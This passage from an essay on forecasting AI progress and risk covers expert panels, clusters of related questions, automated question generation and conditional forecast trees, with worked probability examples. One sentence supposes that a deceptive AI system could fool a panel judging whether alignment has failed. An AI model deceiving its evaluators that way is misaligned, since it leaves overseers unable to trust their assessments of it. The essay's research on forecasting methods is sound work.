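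The panel will also judge whether AGI exists. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, most likely around 2050. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every profession, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is closer to what people mean by AGI than a test that involves assembling a model car. But the regular surveys are due to end in 2028, so someone will have to reconvene the panel to get a verdict in 2030 or 2050.

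Judges may also have an interest in the result. A panel member who predicted a "rapid" verdict could vote for one. That vote would hardly matter on a panel of 300 people but could decide a bet with three judges. On questions about alignment, even an impartial panel could give the wrong verdict if a deceptive system fooled it.

### Many small questions about a large one

Another approach is to ask several small questions that together bear on a large one. Karger and colleagues recommend questions that each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and only weakly with each other. Suppose Ana gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance, and then four early signs appear, each twice as likely if a fast takeoff is coming. If the signs are independent, they multiply her odds by 16, and her estimate should rise to 87%. If all four come from one cause, such as a surge in spending on chips, they only double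 her odds, and her estimate should rise to 46%.

Page, Aiken and Murdick give the most complete worked example in *Future Indices* (2020), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They began with three scenarios for 2025, which differed in how tense US-China relations were and how well the AI industry was doing. They broke each scenario into trends that would precede it, found statistics for each trend, and asked volunteers, mostly graduate students, to forecast those statistics. They then measured how far each forecast departed from the statistic's historical trend.

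For example, on past trends the two countries would have traded about $647 billion of goods in 2021, but the volunteers forecast $505 billion. Page and colleagues divided the difference, $142 billion, by the usual variation around the trend, $156 billion, to get a score of 0.9. Among three other signs of tension, a fall in visas for highly skilled Chinese applicants scored 1.1, worsening public opinion of China scored 0.5, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace scored 0. The average of the four scores was 0.6, but it would have been 0.8 if trade had counted for half of the total and the flights for a tenth.

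The volunteers' forecasts rated the two scenarios with rising tension as more likely than the others, but did not clearly show which of the two was likelier. Page and colleagues chose not to calculate an overall score for each scenario because, with so few statistics, it would have magnified errors in how they had selected and weighted those statistics.

Trade in 2021 exceeded $650 billion, which was close to the old trend and far from the volunteers' forecast. A cluster exposes this kind of error, while reciprocal scoring might have rewarded it. But the trade figures can't show whether trade was a good sign of tension, since two governments can become more hostile while their companies sell each other more.

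CSET's *Forecasting the Future of the DOD-Silicon Valley Relationship* later used a cluster to examine experts' disagreements about the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley. Neither project dealt with alignment. The nearest attempt on takeoff is a round of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute based its questions on the idea that AI could speed up AI research until capabilities explode, and also asked about technology companies' valuations, hiring and data centres. The answers record forecasts about this mechanism, but they are hard to interpret, since a company's value may soar because its AI is speeding up research or because investors are excited.

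Clusters need many questions, and AI can now write them cheaply. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe their system, which drafted 14,073 questions from news stories and company forecasts and kept 1,499. They estimate that about 96% of these were clear enough to settle, compared with about 92% on Metaculus, and that the system resolved questions correctly about 95% of the time.

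One of Bosse and colleagues' five aims was that questions should be consequential, but none of their system's four automatic checks tested whether the answer would matter. The checks covered general quality, ambiguity, whether an AI could settle the question, and whether the answer was too obvious. The researchers assessed whether the questions were consequential afterwards, by sorting them into topics, which ranged from court cases to hurricanes and did not include AI. All the questions were due to settle within about three months. A system like this could produce questions about alignment, but it would need a check on their value of information.

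AI may be able to help with that too. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes a 2023 conference session where half the audience wrote questions that might bear on a larger one, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged how informative these questions were, without knowing that some came from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5. On average, the model's questions were rated more informative than the audience's. The trial was very small, but the model was also far weaker than today's.

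### Comparing models before anything happens

Molly mainly wants to use conditional forecasts to compare how two people think. Each person names an event that would change their credence in the main claim, then estimates how likely the claim is if the event happens and if it doesn't. Working through these steps can change the original answer. Someone who first gives the main claim a 10% chance might give the event a 20% chance, and the claim 45% with the event and 5% without it. Those figures imply 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 5% = 13%. The person then repeats the process for the event itself, and so on, building a tree of questions to compare with someone else's.

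Suppose Ana and Ben both divide catastrophe into three steps. Ana gives an 80% chance that companies build AI able to overpower people, a 50% chance that alignment then fails, and a 75% chance that the failure is catastrophic. Multiplied together, these give 30%. Ben's figures are 60%, 5% and 50%, which give 1.5%. If Ben adopted only Ana's first figure, his result would rise to 2%. Adopting only her third would raise it to about 2.3%, and adopting only her second would raise it to 15%. They therefore disagree mostly about whether alignment will fail, and they can learn this without waiting for anything to happen.

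Two people may also use different concepts to explain the same events. Molly imagines one person who explains two events by a single idea, such as how competent institutions are, and another who treats them as separate. She suggests that each forecast on the other's tree. If Ben can't put a number on one of Ana's steps because he thinks it combines two separate things, they have found a disagreement that a bet on the total would not reveal.

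This method locates a dispute but doesn't score anyone, so Ana can invent her 50% without penalty. "Alignment fails" is also as hard to define here as in a bet. Conditional forecasts can be unstable too. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a group's quick and careful answers about AI disasters pointed in opposite directions.

Karger and colleagues propose to grade such trees by an "evidence ratio". For a main claim *X* and an earlier event *A*, it is roughly

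(average *P*(*X* given *A*) − average *P*(*X* given not *A*)) / (average spread of the answers)

ignoring the sign of the top line. A high ratio means that forecasters expect the event to make a large difference and agree about what it would mean. Agreement is useful for advising a government. But to find out where two camps part ways, people need questions whose meaning is in dispute, and the ratio marks those down.

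A tree of conditional questions can look convincing even when its numbers don't reflect anyone's beliefs. One made-up example starts with whether AI will score above 70% on a programming benchmark by 2030. In that example, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is about 13% if AI passes and 1.4% if it doesn't. AI has since passed. But when the Forecasting Research Institute later asked real forecasters about popular capability milestones, most of the milestones barely affected estimates of extinction.

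The institute's study of the two camps remains the most thorough comparison of this kind on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a simpler, later comparison between slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute's expert panel estimated the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

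If two people shared both of these estimates, but one was certain of fast progress and the other of slow progress, their forecasts would differ by 8 points. The 2023 camps ended about 20 points apart when forecasting a worse catastrophe. Disagreement about near-term speed is therefore unlikely to explain most of a gap that size.

In their written reasons, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before deaths reached a tenth of the population. People could turn this disagreement into a conditional question, such as whether a major government will restrict AI within a year of the first incident that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. They might have to wait a while for the answer. The median expert gave such an incident a 62% chance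 by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one in four chance of coming by 2031, which together imply about a 15% chance by 2031.
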